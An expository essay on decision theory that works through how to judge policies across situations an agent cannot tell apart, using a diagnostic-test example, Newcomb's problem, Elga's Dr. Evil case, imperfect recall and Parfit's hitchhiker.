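# Judging a decision policy across cases the agent cannot tell apart

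## Policies, information and three times to judge a choice

Decision theory studies how an agent (anyone or anything that makes choices) should choose when it does not know everything that affects the result. Game theory extends this to several agents whose choices affect one another. In both fields, an agent may be unable to tell certain situations apart. It must then respond to them in the same way, even though a response that works well in one may work badly in another. The standing example is a stranded hitchhiker who pays any driver who takes them to town, including one who never tried to predict whether they would pay.

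Some theorists regard that second payment as a normal loss under a rule that does well overall. Others think that an agent who hands over money for nothing has chosen badly, however good the rule may be. Much depends on whether one judges the choice before the agent has learned anything, when it acts, or after the result is known. A medical example with no strategy in it is enough to show how the three judgments differ.

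### A doctor, a test and two diseases

A doctor sees patients with a fever that comes from one of two diseases. Disease A is common and mild, disease B rarer and severe. Each has its own drug, no patient can take both, and the wrong drug does nothing. Drug A spares a patient with disease A 5 days of illness. Drug B spares a patient with disease B 20 days. The doctor has one blood test to go on, and it is not a very good one. Out of every 100 patients, the results come out like this:

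| Test result | Disease A | Disease B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Negative | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The doctor can choose a drug for positive results and a drug for negative ones. She cannot give drug A to the 24 patients and drug B to the 16, because nothing she sees distinguishes the two groups. Whichever drug she chooses for a positive result will be wrong for some patients.

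A *state* is a way the world might be in the respects that matter, here the patient's disease. An *observation* is the information the agent has when it acts, including its memories, here the test result. An *act* is one of the agent's options, and an act and a state together determine an outcome. A *policy* is a rule that specifies an act for each possible observation. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defines policies as "mappings from observations to actions", and game theorists call them strategies. With two possible test results and two drugs, the doctor has four policies to choose from.

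A *probability* measures how confident the agent is in something, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the doctor can read hers off the table. The *expected value* of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. Giving everyone drug A, for instance, has an expected value of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 days per patient. (The literature usually speaks of expected *utility*, where utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome. Days and dollars will do here.)

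### Information sets

Game theorists draw the doctor's problem as a tree. Chance picks the disease and then the test result, whose odds depend on the disease. The doctor then picks a drug at one of four decision points: disease A with a positive result, disease B with a positive result, disease A with a negative result, or disease B with a negative result.

An *information set* is a group of one player's decision points that are "indistinguishable to that player given his or her observations" (lecture notes for MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning*, 2024). The doctor has two information sets, one for each test result, with two decision points in each. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds to its definition that the same acts must be available at every point in the set. Otherwise, the player could use the available acts to tell the points apart.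 If drug B ran out only when the patient had disease A, for example, the doctor could diagnose the disease by checking whether the drug was in stock.

A strategy assigns an act to each information set, not to each decision point. The doctor cannot follow a rule such as "if the test is positive and the patient has disease A, give drug A", because she never learns which disease the patient has. If she could recognise all four decision points, she would have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 strategies to choose from. With two information sets, she has 2 × 2 = 4.

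The restriction also applies when a player chooses at random. A player may assign probabilities to the acts at an information set instead of picking one, so two patients with positive results may receive different drugs. But the probabilities are the same whether the patient has disease A or disease B. Randomizing would not improve the doctor's expected result either. If she gives drug B to a positive patient with probability q, the expected value is 8q + 3(1 − q) days, which is highest when q is 1.

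A second way to randomise is to draw a whole policy by lot at the start and stick to it. Foo and Schipper cite Harold Kuhn's 1953 theorem that every such lottery has an equivalent set of odds at the separate information sets if and only if the player has perfect recall. A player has perfect recall if she never forgets what she knew or did.

### Before, during and after

*Prior evaluation* (economists say *ex ante*) judges a policy by its expected value before the agent has observed anything. Suppose the doctor gives drug B after a positive result and drug A after a negative one. Of every 100 patients, 16 gain 20 days and 56 gain 5, for a total of 600 days, or 6 per patient. Giving everyone the same drug, whether A or B, yields 4 days per patient. The remaining policy, drug A after a positive result and drug B after a negative one, yields 2.

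*Evaluation at the time of choice* judges an act by its expected value given all the agent knows when it acts. Once the doctor has a positive result, the probability of disease A is 24/40, or 0.6, so drug A is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 days and drug B is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8. She should give drug B, even though the patient probably has disease A. After a negative result, drug A is worth about 4.7 days and drug B about 1.3.

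*Evaluation by outcome* (*ex post*) judges a choice by what followed from it. By this standard, the doctor's record looks much worse. Her best policy gives the wrong drug to 28 patients in 100, including 24 of the 40 who test positive. Each of the 28 is an *unlucky case*, meaning one in which the policy with the best prior expected value does worse than an alternative would have done. The doctor knew from the start that there would be about 28 such cases, but she could not know which patients they would be.

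The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* makes a related distinction between what an agent ought to do given all the facts and what it ought to do given its beliefs. In its example, miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and the agent does not know which. The best choice given all the facts is to block the shaft the miners are in, but the best choice given what the agent knows is arguably to block neither. So an agent may choose well while knowing that some other act would turn out better.

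### When the first two evaluations agree

Prior evaluation and evaluation at the time of choice picked the same drugs for the doctor. This was no accident. Write P for probability, s for a state, o for an observation, π(o) for the act that policy π assigns to o, and U(s, π(o)) for the value of that act in that state. Then the prior value of the policy is

V(π) = Σₒ P(o) × [ Σₛ P(s | o) × U(s, π(o)) ]

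The part in square brackets is the value of the act at the time of choice, once the agent has seen o. The rest takes a weighted average of these values over the things the agent might see. For the doctor's best policy, this average is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4.67, which is 6 again.

The sum splits into two parts, one for each test result, and the drug chosen for a result affects only that result's part. The doctor therefore maximizes the total by maximizing each part. She does the same when she waits for the result and then picks the better drug, so the best policy consists of the best act for each result.

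In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the computer engineer Wei Dai describes an urn holding five red and five white balls. Before each draw, a program has to output the probability that the next ball is red, and it is scored for accuracy. Of all the rules for turning past draws into a prediction, the one with the best average score over every order in which the balls might come out is to predict the share of red among the remaining balls. That share is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. A person who revised probabilities after each draw in the textbook way would get the same numbers, but finding the best rule doesn't involve any revising.

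The argument relies on two conditions. First, nobody can react to the policy itself, because P(s) and P(o) must stay the same whichever policy the agent follows. Second, the agent must forget nothing. If the agent might face the same decision twice without knowing it, the same π(o) applies both times, and the sum no longer separates.

It also helps if the agent's preferences stay the same over time. A person may prefer the larger, later reward when both are a year away, but the smaller, sooner one when it is close. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on the discussion forum where much of this theory took shape, defines agents like this as *dynamically inconsistent* because, given the chance to commit early, they would sometimes strictly prefer a different choice from the one they make in the moment. Stable preferences would remove this inconsistency, but not the kind that appears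 when somebody reacts to the agent's policy.

Suppose the doctor's hospital manager dislikes the price of drug B. She interviews the doctor once, forecasts what the doctor will prescribe, and is hardly ever wrong. If she forecasts that the doctor will never prescribe drug B, she assigns a nurse, whose care spares each of the doctor's patients 3 days of illness whichever drug they take. She does not check prescriptions afterwards. She is a *predictor*, someone who forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses.

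Giving everyone drug A is now worth about 4 + 3 = 7 days per patient. The old policy is still worth about 6, because a doctor who would follow it almost never gets the nurse. Drug A for everyone is therefore better by prior evaluation. But suppose the nurse is already on the ward when a patient with a positive result arrives. Drug B is worth 8 + 3 = 11 days to that patient and drug A only 3 + 3 = 6, and the doctor's prescription can't change the manager's decision. Drug B is therefore better when judged by its expected value at that moment. The dispute is about cases like this, where the two evaluations give different results.

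### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers usually approach the dispute through a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she forecast that the agent would take only box B. She has already made her forecast and left, and the agent must now choose.

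The four theories relevant here all favour the option with the highest expected value. They disagree about how to calculate it, particularly about what to hold fixed when imagining each option.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. News that the agent had one-boxed would make it 99% likely that box B was full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. News that the agent had two-boxed would make it 99% likely that box B was empty, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box, and with these payoffs would do so whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 50.05%.

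*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act expected to cause the best results. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If the probability that it is full is x, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000x and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever x is, so the causal decision theorist takes both boxes. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, contrast CDT with EDT by how each weighs K, the facts that an act has no causal influence over. An evidential decision theorist uses Pr(K | A), their probability given the act A, and a causal decision theorist uses Pr(K), their unconditional probability.

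*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* presents a vivid argument for two-boxing, in which a friend who wants the agent to do well has seen inside box B. Whether the box is full or empty, the friend will recommend taking both boxes. So the agent, unlike the rescuer at the mine, knows which act is best in light of all the facts, and one-boxing means passing it over. This is a serious argument that one-boxers need to answer, and they usually reply that nearly everyone who follows the friend's advice goes home with $1,000.

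*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is the view that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of the agent to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, yet both return 7336 for 6288 + 1048. If the agent's procedure returns "one box", then very probably an accurate model of it returned "one box" yesterday and the million is there. So the functional decision theorist takes one box. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that FDT uses the same formula as causal decision theory. It differs in treating the forecast as under the agent's influence.

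FDT and EDT can recommend different actions. Suppose that smoking does no harm, but that a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Smoking would then be evidence of cancer, so on the standard reading of EDT the agent should abstain. Some defenders of EDT reply that the desire to smoke already provides this evidence, and acting on it adds none. A functional decision theorist smokes, because a lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a problem with FDT. The agent has to ask what would follow if a fixed procedure returned an output that it logically cannot return, and nobody yet has a satisfactory account of how to do this.

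*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) is the view that one should follow the policy that looked best before any observation, whatever one has since observed. Wei Dai described it, though not yet by that name, in the post with the urn, which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) has the agent compute the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before any input arrives. When an input does arrive, the agent looks up what the best mapping prescribes for it. In Newcomb's problem the agent sees the same two boxes whatever the predictor forecast, so there are only two policies to compare, and one-boxing has the higher expected utility.

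Wei Dai's first version also used prior beliefs, but it compared acts one at a time, which turned out to be a mistake. In an example from LessWrong, an agent sees a coin land and then chooses between $10 and $20. It gets nothing unless a simulation of the same agent, shown the other side of the coin, makes the same choice. If the agent picks each act separately, it may take the $10 because it expects the simulation to do so. An agent that compares whole policies takes the $20, because the best policy is to choose $20 whichever way the coin lands.

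EDT, FDT and UDT agree on Newcomb's problem, but EDT departs from the other two if the agent sees inside box B before choosing. Taking the extra $1,000 is then better news whether the box is full or empty, so an evidential decision theorist takes both boxes. A good predictor will have foreseen this and left box B empty. The evidential decision theorist would therefore pay to keep the box shut, and one of the exercises in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* is to show that they would pay £500. EDT, like CDT, evaluates options at the time of choice, so what the agent has learned by then can change its verdict. UDT instead turns prior evaluation into a rule for acting.

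The causal decision theorist has a similar difficulty even when no one opens a box. Before the predictor makes her forecast, they would immediately sign a contract that binds them to take only box B, as Yudkowsky and Soares observe. Signing would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing, and so would very probably cause the million to be there. But they would refuse the same contract an hour after the forecast, because by then it could only cost them $1,000.

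## Why situations that look the same call for the same act

Neither one-boxers nor two-boxers can take one box when box B is full and two when it is empty, because box B is opaque and looks the same either way. Similarly, the doctor could not tell her 40 positive results apart.

Two situations are *indistinguishable* for an agent if they give her the same observations and memories. Write o(s) for everything she observes and remembers in situation s. Then for any policy π,

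if o(s₁) = o(s₂), then π(o(s₁)) = π(o(s₂)).

If a policy is a function from what an agent observes to what she does, it must assign the same act to situations that look the same to her, because a function has only one value for each input. Theorists use this mathematical point to make three different claims, about what an agent can do, how to model her, and what it is rational for her to do. Each claim needs its own argument, and a person can accept one while rejecting another.

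### A limit, a modelling rule and a norm

An agent who follows a single rule cannot respond to a difference she does not notice. Suppose the doctor gives drug B to one patient with a positive result and drug A to another. She may have noticed that the second patient had a rash, in which case she could tell the two patients apart. Or she may have noticed nothing and picked up the wrong bottle. Then the difference did not come from her rule, and there is no reason to expect her mistakes to favour the patients who need drug A. Either way, she cannot sort patients by a disease she cannot detect. This conclusion seems about as secure as any in the subject. But it applies only to a single rule, and two doctors who see the same result may well prescribe different drugs.

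Game theorists build this limit into their models by defining strategies on information sets. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) let the player form beliefs about which point in an information set she has reached, but her strategy cannot depend on which point it actually is.

*Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2016) discusses a game that shows what goes wrong if a policy can choose different acts in situations that look the same to the agent. Chance moves left or right with equal probability, and the player sees which. She may stop and collect 2, or continue. If she continues, she forgets which way chance moved and has to choose L or R. After a left move, L earns 3 and R loses 6. After a right move, L loses 2 and R earns 4. Her best policy is to stop after a left move, continue after a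 right move, and then choose R. This earns (2 + 4)/2 = 3 on average.

Now suppose chance moves left. The player notices that she could get 3 instead of 2 by continuing and choosing L, so she changes her plan. If she does this after every left move and keeps the original plan after every right move, she averages (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. No strategy that respects her information sets averages that much, because she is choosing L at one point and R at another that she supposedly cannot tell apart. She can do this only by remembering which plan she is following, and from that she can work out which way chance moved. Halpern and Pass conclude that for such a player the information sets misdescribe what she knows. The best argument for the modelling rule is that, without it, a theorist credits players with information they lack in the model.

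The theorist still has to decide which points to group into one information set. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a driver who does not realise that he is at the 17th exit on a highway. He may have lost count, or he may picture every exit perfectly but be unable to work out which one this is. They also assume that the player has no outside help in keeping track. If the driver had a notebook, the theorist would have to draw the information sets differently.

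According to the norm, if two situations give an agent the same evidence, and she wants the same things in both, then the same acts are rational for her in both. The best argument for this is that whatever makes an act rational must be available to the agent. Suppose drug B were the rational prescription for one of the doctor's patients who tested positive, and drug A for another. The reason for the difference would have to be one she did not have. She could miss it without any fault in her thinking, so it looks more like a fact about her luck than about her rationality.

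This norm implies only that an act acceptable in one situation is acceptable in the other, so it does not oblige her to do the same thing twice when two acts are equally good. The norm does not follow from the limit on what she can do, because the fact that she will give both patients drug B does not show that drug B is the rational choice for either.

### Tossing a coin in the trunk of a car

The doctor would gain nothing by choosing at random, but some agents would. Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* describes a man called O'Leary who spends the night locked in the trunk of his car. He wakes briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and by 2:00 he has forgotten the earlier waking. We can add to Elga's story that the lid has a left catch and a right catch. O'Leary can release one each time he wakes, he cannot feel whether either is already open, and he gets out only if he releases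 both.

If O'Leary's rule is "release the left catch", he releases the left catch twice and stays where he is. The rule "release the right catch" fails in the same way. But if he tosses a coin to choose a catch each time he wakes, he has a 50% chance of releasing a different catch each time and getting out. The odds are the same at both wakings, but his acts can differ.

The tosses must be independent. If O'Leary had tossed one coin at bedtime and stuck to the result, he would have released the same catch twice. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) show this distinction in the diagrams of *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*. An agent who cannot remember whether she has already decided has one rule for both decisions, and each arrow from the rule to a decision represents a separate random draw with the same odds.

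One can also keep the strict principle by counting how the coin lands as something O'Leary observes, which mostly just changes how the case is described. Seeing heads and seeing tails are then distinguishable situations, and he does the same thing whenever he sees heads.

Randomising rarely helps an agent who acts alone. She always has a fixed policy at least as good as any randomised one, unless she may meet the same decision twice in one run without knowing it. Piccione and Rubinstein give a proof of this, which they credit to a 1957 paper by Isbell. The exception for repeated decisions applies to O'Leary but not to the doctor.

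### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

O'Leary does not know what time it is, whereas the agent in Elga's main case does not know who he is. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth, when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message. It tells him that the Force has created an exact duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation, and that Dup is reading the same message. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him otherwise. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

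Dr. Evil would like to hold out if he is the original and surrender if he is Dup. He cannot do this, because everything he could consult is the same in both cases. He also cannot tell from his memories which one he is, because Dup remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind too. If Dr. Evil concludes from these memories that he is certainly the original, Dup will conclude the same and be wrong. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should instead be exactly 50% confident that he is the original, and should surrender.

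Suppose Dr. Evil cares only about himself and values carrying out his plan at 10, torture at −100, and surrender at 0. If he thinks he is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate, the expected value of holding out is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45. He would have to be about 91% sure that he was the original for holding out to be better than surrendering.

Elga's rule of equal credence applies only to predicaments that look the same and belong to the same possible world, meaning one complete way things could be. Dr. Evil and Dup both exist, and the only question is which one he is. Elga calls it absurd to extend the rule to every pair of look-alike predicaments, since everyone would then have to take the hypothesis that they are a deceived brain in a vat as seriously as the hypothesis that they are an ordinary person. Similarly, the doctor must treat her two kinds of positive patient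 alike, but she doesn't have to think they are equally common.

Why exactly 50% for Dr. Evil? Elga argues from a simpler case in which researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps. They also toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, which makes no difference to the duplication. In the morning, Al and the duplicate wake up feeling just the same. Elga makes three claims about how confident Al should be that the coin landed heads:

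- On waking, he should be 10% confident.
- If he learned that he was Al, he should still be 10% confident.
- If he learned that either he was Al and the coin landed heads, or he was the duplicate and it landed tails, he should again be 10% confident.

By the last two claims, "heads and I am Al" has 10% of the combined probability when paired with either "tails and I am Al" or "tails and I am the duplicate". So those two tails possibilities are equally likely, and since tails has a probability of 90%, each gets 45%. "Heads and I am Al" must then be 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and I am the duplicate". Al should therefore be 45% + 5% = 50% confident that he is Al.

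The last of the three claims is the controversial one. To support it, Elga changes the story so that only Al wakes up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes up if it lands tails. A man who trusted his memories would wake up, remember being Al, and conclude that the coin had landed heads. Al could foresee the night before that whoever woke would reach this conclusion, even though heads had only a 10% chance. Elga takes this to show that the man cannot tell from his memories who he is.

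This is a strong reply to anyone who trusts the memories completely. It is less decisive against the view, which Elga also rejects, that the memories should still count for a little. But a little weight would not move Dr. Evil from 50% to 91%.

Elga is not entirely comfortable with what this implies. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling the battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all in his state of mind and all facing torture if they *did* surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions.

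### A hundred and one cups of coffee

The discussion so far has treated looking the same as *transitive*, meaning that if a first situation looks the same as a second, and the second the same as a third, then the first looks the same as the third. Game theorists assume this from the start. For example, the University of Amsterdam slides *Game Theory 2024* (2024) represent what a player cannot distinguish by an equivalence relation, which is transitive by definition. Without this assumption, information sets could overlap.

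Human perception does not divide cases so neatly. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) questioned the corresponding assumption about preference, that a person who is indifferent between neighbouring options in a chain is also indifferent between its ends. In Luce's example, as Suzuki (2010) presents it in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, a man faces 401 cups of coffee, with sugar increasing from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. He is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but prefers the first to the last. One explanation is that people cannot tell very close quantities apart.

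A smaller set of 101 cups, numbered 0 to 100, raises a problem for the principle. Cup 0 has no sugar, and each later cup has one grain (about 65 milligrams) more than the one before, so cup 100 is sweet. A taster wants to accept unsweetened coffee and send back sweet coffee, but she cannot tell any cup from its neighbour. If she must therefore treat neighbours alike, she must treat cup 1 like cup 0, cup 2 like cup 1, and so on up to cup 100. She has to accept them all or send them all back, although she could tell from one sip whether she had cup 0 or cup 100.

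The mistake is to treat "cannot tell apart" as a relation between cups, when a rule works on the signals the taster receives. Suppose each sip produces a sensation equal to the number of grains plus an error, where the error is equally likely to be any whole number from −5 to 5. She sends a cup back when the sensation is 50 or more. Cups 44 and below always pass, and cups 55 and above always go back. Cup 50 goes back 6 times in 11, and cup 51 goes back 7 times in 11. The rule therefore treats neighbouring cups nearly the same, even though it treats the two ends of the series in opposite ways.

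Having the same sensation is a transitive relation, so the sips fall into separate groups even though the cups do not. The taster responds with the same act to any two sips that produce the same sensation. The sensation from cup 0 is never above 5 and the sensation from cup 100 is never below 95, so the taster need not treat those cups alike. The principle holds if it is applied to signals, not to cases the agent would fail to distinguish side by side.

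### When the agent cannot tell what her evidence is

The taster responds differently to sensations of 49 and 50, yet she may not know which of the two she has just had. This does not affect what she can do, since her rule can respond to a sensation she could not describe. But it raises a problem for the norm. If rationality depends on evidence, and an agent cannot always tell what her evidence is, two situations might seem the same to her and still call for different acts.

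*Externalists* about evidence hold that a person's evidence depends partly on the world outside her mind. In *E = K, but what about R?*, Williamson defends a version on which a person's evidence is all and only what she knows. Evidence has to be able to rule out hypotheses, and false evidence could rule out a true hypothesis, so evidence consists only of truths.

Suppose a woman looks at a knife and seems to see blood on it. In the good case there is blood, and she knows this because she sees it. In the bad case there is none, and a demon has given her a perfect illusion. She cannot tell the cases apart from the inside, but she knows there is blood on the knife only in the good case, so on Williamson's account her evidence differs between them. He is writing about belief, but the point carries over to action. Calling the police could be the rational response to her evidence in the good case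 but not in the bad one, even though she would call them in both.

An *internalist*, who thinks that what a person ought to believe or do depends on her own state of mind, will ask how she could follow a norm like that. Williamson replies that appealing to her state of mind does not help, since it is often hard to know what one is feeling. He argues that the woman in the bad case has good habits of thought, which lead her astray because her circumstances are unfavourable. He gives her credit for the habits but denies that her evidence supports the belief they produce.

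Bradley (2026), in *Internalism without cartesianism privilege*, defends internalism while conceding that people do not always know their own minds. Someone who is only just cold may be unable to tell that she is cold, and so cannot follow the toy norm "if you are cold, you ought to dance". But she may be able to tell that she is not hot, and can then follow the weaker norm "if you are not hot, you may dance". Bradley argues that in every situation there is some norm the agent can use, although no single norm of this kind is usable in every situation.

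He also combines them into one long "Uber-norm", with a clause for each body of evidence that a person could know by reflection that she had. If her accessible evidence is C, she ought to do one thing, and if it is D, another. This is close to a policy that takes accessible evidence as its input. Bradley holds that a clause applies because of the evidence she can access, whether or not she knows that it is *all* the evidence she can access. This shows that some clause always applies to her, but it is harder to show that she can always find the right one.

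Salow's *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* gives internalists another argument. Imagine someone who would like to believe that she is popular, whether or not she is. Salow argues that she could not set up an inquiry that she expected to come out mostly in favour, and that this supports a principle about people's access to their own evidence. Externalism seems to make such an inquiry easy. If sincere praise gives her knowledge, while flattery that she cannot detect leaves her evidence as it was, then asking a friend can strengthen her case for thinking herself popular but can never weaken it.

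Externalism is appealing partly because it promises an answer to the sceptic. If it is right, ordinary people have evidence that their deceived duplicates lack. Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, finds this implausible and thinks there is a much better response to scepticism.

The dispute matters less for the cases here than it might seem to. The externalist's objection requires a pair of situations in which the agent knows something in one that she does not know in the other. The doctor knows the test result in both of her situations and the disease in neither, so her evidence is the same on either account. The same is true of an agent looking at an opaque box. The objection has force when the agent thinks she knows something in both situations but is deceived in one of them. Even then, an externalist can agree that the same evidence makes the same act rational, and deny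 only that situations that look the same must provide the same evidence.

### The policies that remain

Dr. Evil and Dup can each surrender or hold out, which makes four combinations. Leaving aside choices made by coin flip, the principle rules out the two in which they act differently. That leaves both surrendering or both holding out, and the principle gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

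Elga's recommendation depended on what Dr. Evil should believe after reading the message. But suppose Dr. Evil had considered such messages the day before, when he was sure who he was and cared nothing for duplicates. With the same payoffs, holding out would have been worth 10 to him as a policy and surrendering 0. So he should hold out if he evaluates the policies beforehand, but surrender if he evaluates them at the time of choice. An updateless agent who ranked policies by his preferences of the day before would hold out, while a causal or evidential decision theorist who accepted Elga's 50% would surrender. Under all three theories, Dr. Evil and Dup would do the same thing.

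The hitchhiker who cannot tell which kind of driver they have also has two uniform policies, paying both drivers or paying neither. Even if an agent cannot tell situations apart, it takes a separate argument to show that the agent should do whatever is best across all of them. A two-boxer, for example, cannot tell a full box from an empty one, and she acts the same way in both cases by taking both boxes.

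## Judging a policy over all the cases it covers

An agent can choose among the remaining policies by picking the one that had the highest expected value before the agent observed anything. On this view, an act is right if it belongs to that policy, whether or not it turns out well in the case at hand or looks like a good idea when the agent performs it. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory applies this standard directly, and Yudkowsky and Soares defend a theory that usually leads to the same choices.

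The earlier formula for the value of a policy needs one change, because other people may now react to the policy itself. With o(s) again standing for what the agent observes in situation s, the value becomes

V(π) = Σₛ P(s | π) × U(s, π(o(s)))

P(s | π) is the probability of s if the agent follows policy π. For the doctor, this probability was the same under every policy, since her prescribing habits do not affect which disease a patient has. For an agent who deals with a predictor, it varies with the policy. If π* is the policy with the highest value, the right act after observing o is π*(o).

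On this view, a policy's average already accounts for its losses. The doctor's best policy gives the wrong drug to 24 of the 40 patients who test positive. Those 24 gain no days, but the policy still averages 6 days per patient, more than any other. Accepting that average and then marking the policy down for the 24 patients would count them twice. A critic could fairly object if another policy helped them without harming anyone else. But the doctor can give them drug A only by giving it to the other 16 as well, which would gain the 24 patients a total of 120 days and lose the 16 patients 320.

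Hardly anyone disputes this about the doctor, because following her best policy also means choosing the best act each time. The hitchhiker is a harder case.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a lift to the city, but only if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to him. He cannot enforce the agreement, but he can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, should she pay?

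In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Yudkowsky (2016) casts the driver as Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studies fleeting facial expressions, and makes both the driver and the hitchhiker perfectly selfish. The hitchhiker feels no gratitude, places no value on keeping her word, and has no reputation to worry about, so none of these can motivate her to pay.

A passenger who follows CDT will not pay. Once she reaches the cash machine, nothing she does can put her back in the desert, so paying would only cost her $1,000. An evidential decision theorist will not pay either. She can already see that she is in the city, so paying would bring no further good news about her survival. Both can foresee this in the desert, so when the driver asks whether they will pay and they say yes, he sees that they are lying and drives off.

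An updateless passenger compares the two policies as they looked beforehand. If she values death at $0 and survival at $1,000,000, and the driver misreads both payers and refusers 1% of the time, then paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 and refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. She therefore pays, and she still thinks she should when she reaches the cash machine. A functional decision theorist also pays, because she reasons that if her procedure returned "refuse" in the city, the driver would almost certainly have left her behind.

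With these payoffs, paying is the better policy whenever the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03%, so he doesn't need to be nearly as good as Ekman. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* points out that people reveal a good deal about how they will behave, and that some do so by writing long blog posts about it. The post also compares the driver to an employer who will hire only people he expects not to slack off.

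### Arguments for paying on arrival

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver is equivalent to taking one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if the agent saw both boxes full. Similarly, the driver provides something worth $1,000,000 if and only if he predicts that the passenger will pay $1,000 afterwards.

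Yet some people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this may be because one story draws attention to the money left behind and the other to death in the desert, or because refusing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that we should put little trust in intuitions that depend this much on how a problem is presented. That seems right, but it applies equally to the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay, so they need other arguments.

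One argument for paying is about precommitment. A causal decision theorist in the desert would sign a binding contract to pay, just as she would have signed one before Newcomb's predictor made its forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had, which requires no contract. A reader who commented on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* objects that people generally cannot bind themselves by resolving to do something. Someone who resolves today to wash the dishes tomorrow still has to decide tomorrow, and may treat the resolution as advice from an earlier self. This is true, but it shows only that the passenger is free to refuse, and does not settle whether she should.

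Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. The evidential decision theorist who would pay to keep box B shut would also pay for a blindfold here, so that she could not tell whether she had reached the city when she decided about the fare. Blindfolded, she would choose to pay the fare, because paying would be evidence that she had reached the city. An updateless passenger would not need the blindfold. A causal decision theorist would not want it either, because she would refuse to pay the fare with or without it, on the grounds that her choice cannot move her out of the desert. The argument therefore counts against EDT but not CDT.

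Against CDT, Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on the idea that a correct theory should endorse its own use. CDT does not, because a causal decision theorist who expected to meet such drivers would change how she makes decisions if she could. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this and hold that a rational agent may be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that endorse their own use. Neither side seems likely to persuade the other on this point alone, and Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on the fact that payers tend to end up better off.

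These arguments have won over few academic philosophers. In *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts the number of academic decision theorists who accept FDT at zero. He first counted Ben Levinstein, who has written about the theory with Soares, but then corrected himself. A reader objected that the count leaves out philosophers in industry, and that many of them accept some form of FDT.

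### When some drivers would have taken anyone

Now suppose only some drivers care whether the passenger will pay. A share r of drivers read passengers perfectly and rescue exactly those who will pay. The rest are *non-reading drivers*, who rescue everyone they find. Both kinds ask the same question in the desert and expect the same $1,000 in town, so the passenger cannot tell which kind she has met.

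| Policy | Reading driver (share r) | Non-reading driver (share 1 − r) | Prior expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $999,000 | $999,000 | $999,000 |
| Never pay | $0 | $1,000,000 | (1 − r) × $1,000,000 |

Paying is the better policy when 999,000 is greater than (1 − r) × 1,000,000, which is true when more than one driver in a thousand can read the agent (r > 0.001).

Suppose 1 driver in 100 can tell whether a stranded person will pay. Of every 100 stranded people who would pay, 99 give $1,000 to a driver who would have rescued them anyway, wasting $99,000 in total. The hundredth gains $999,000, because her driver would otherwise have left her to die. Together, the 100 payers are still $900,000 better off than 100 refusers, an average of $9,000 each.

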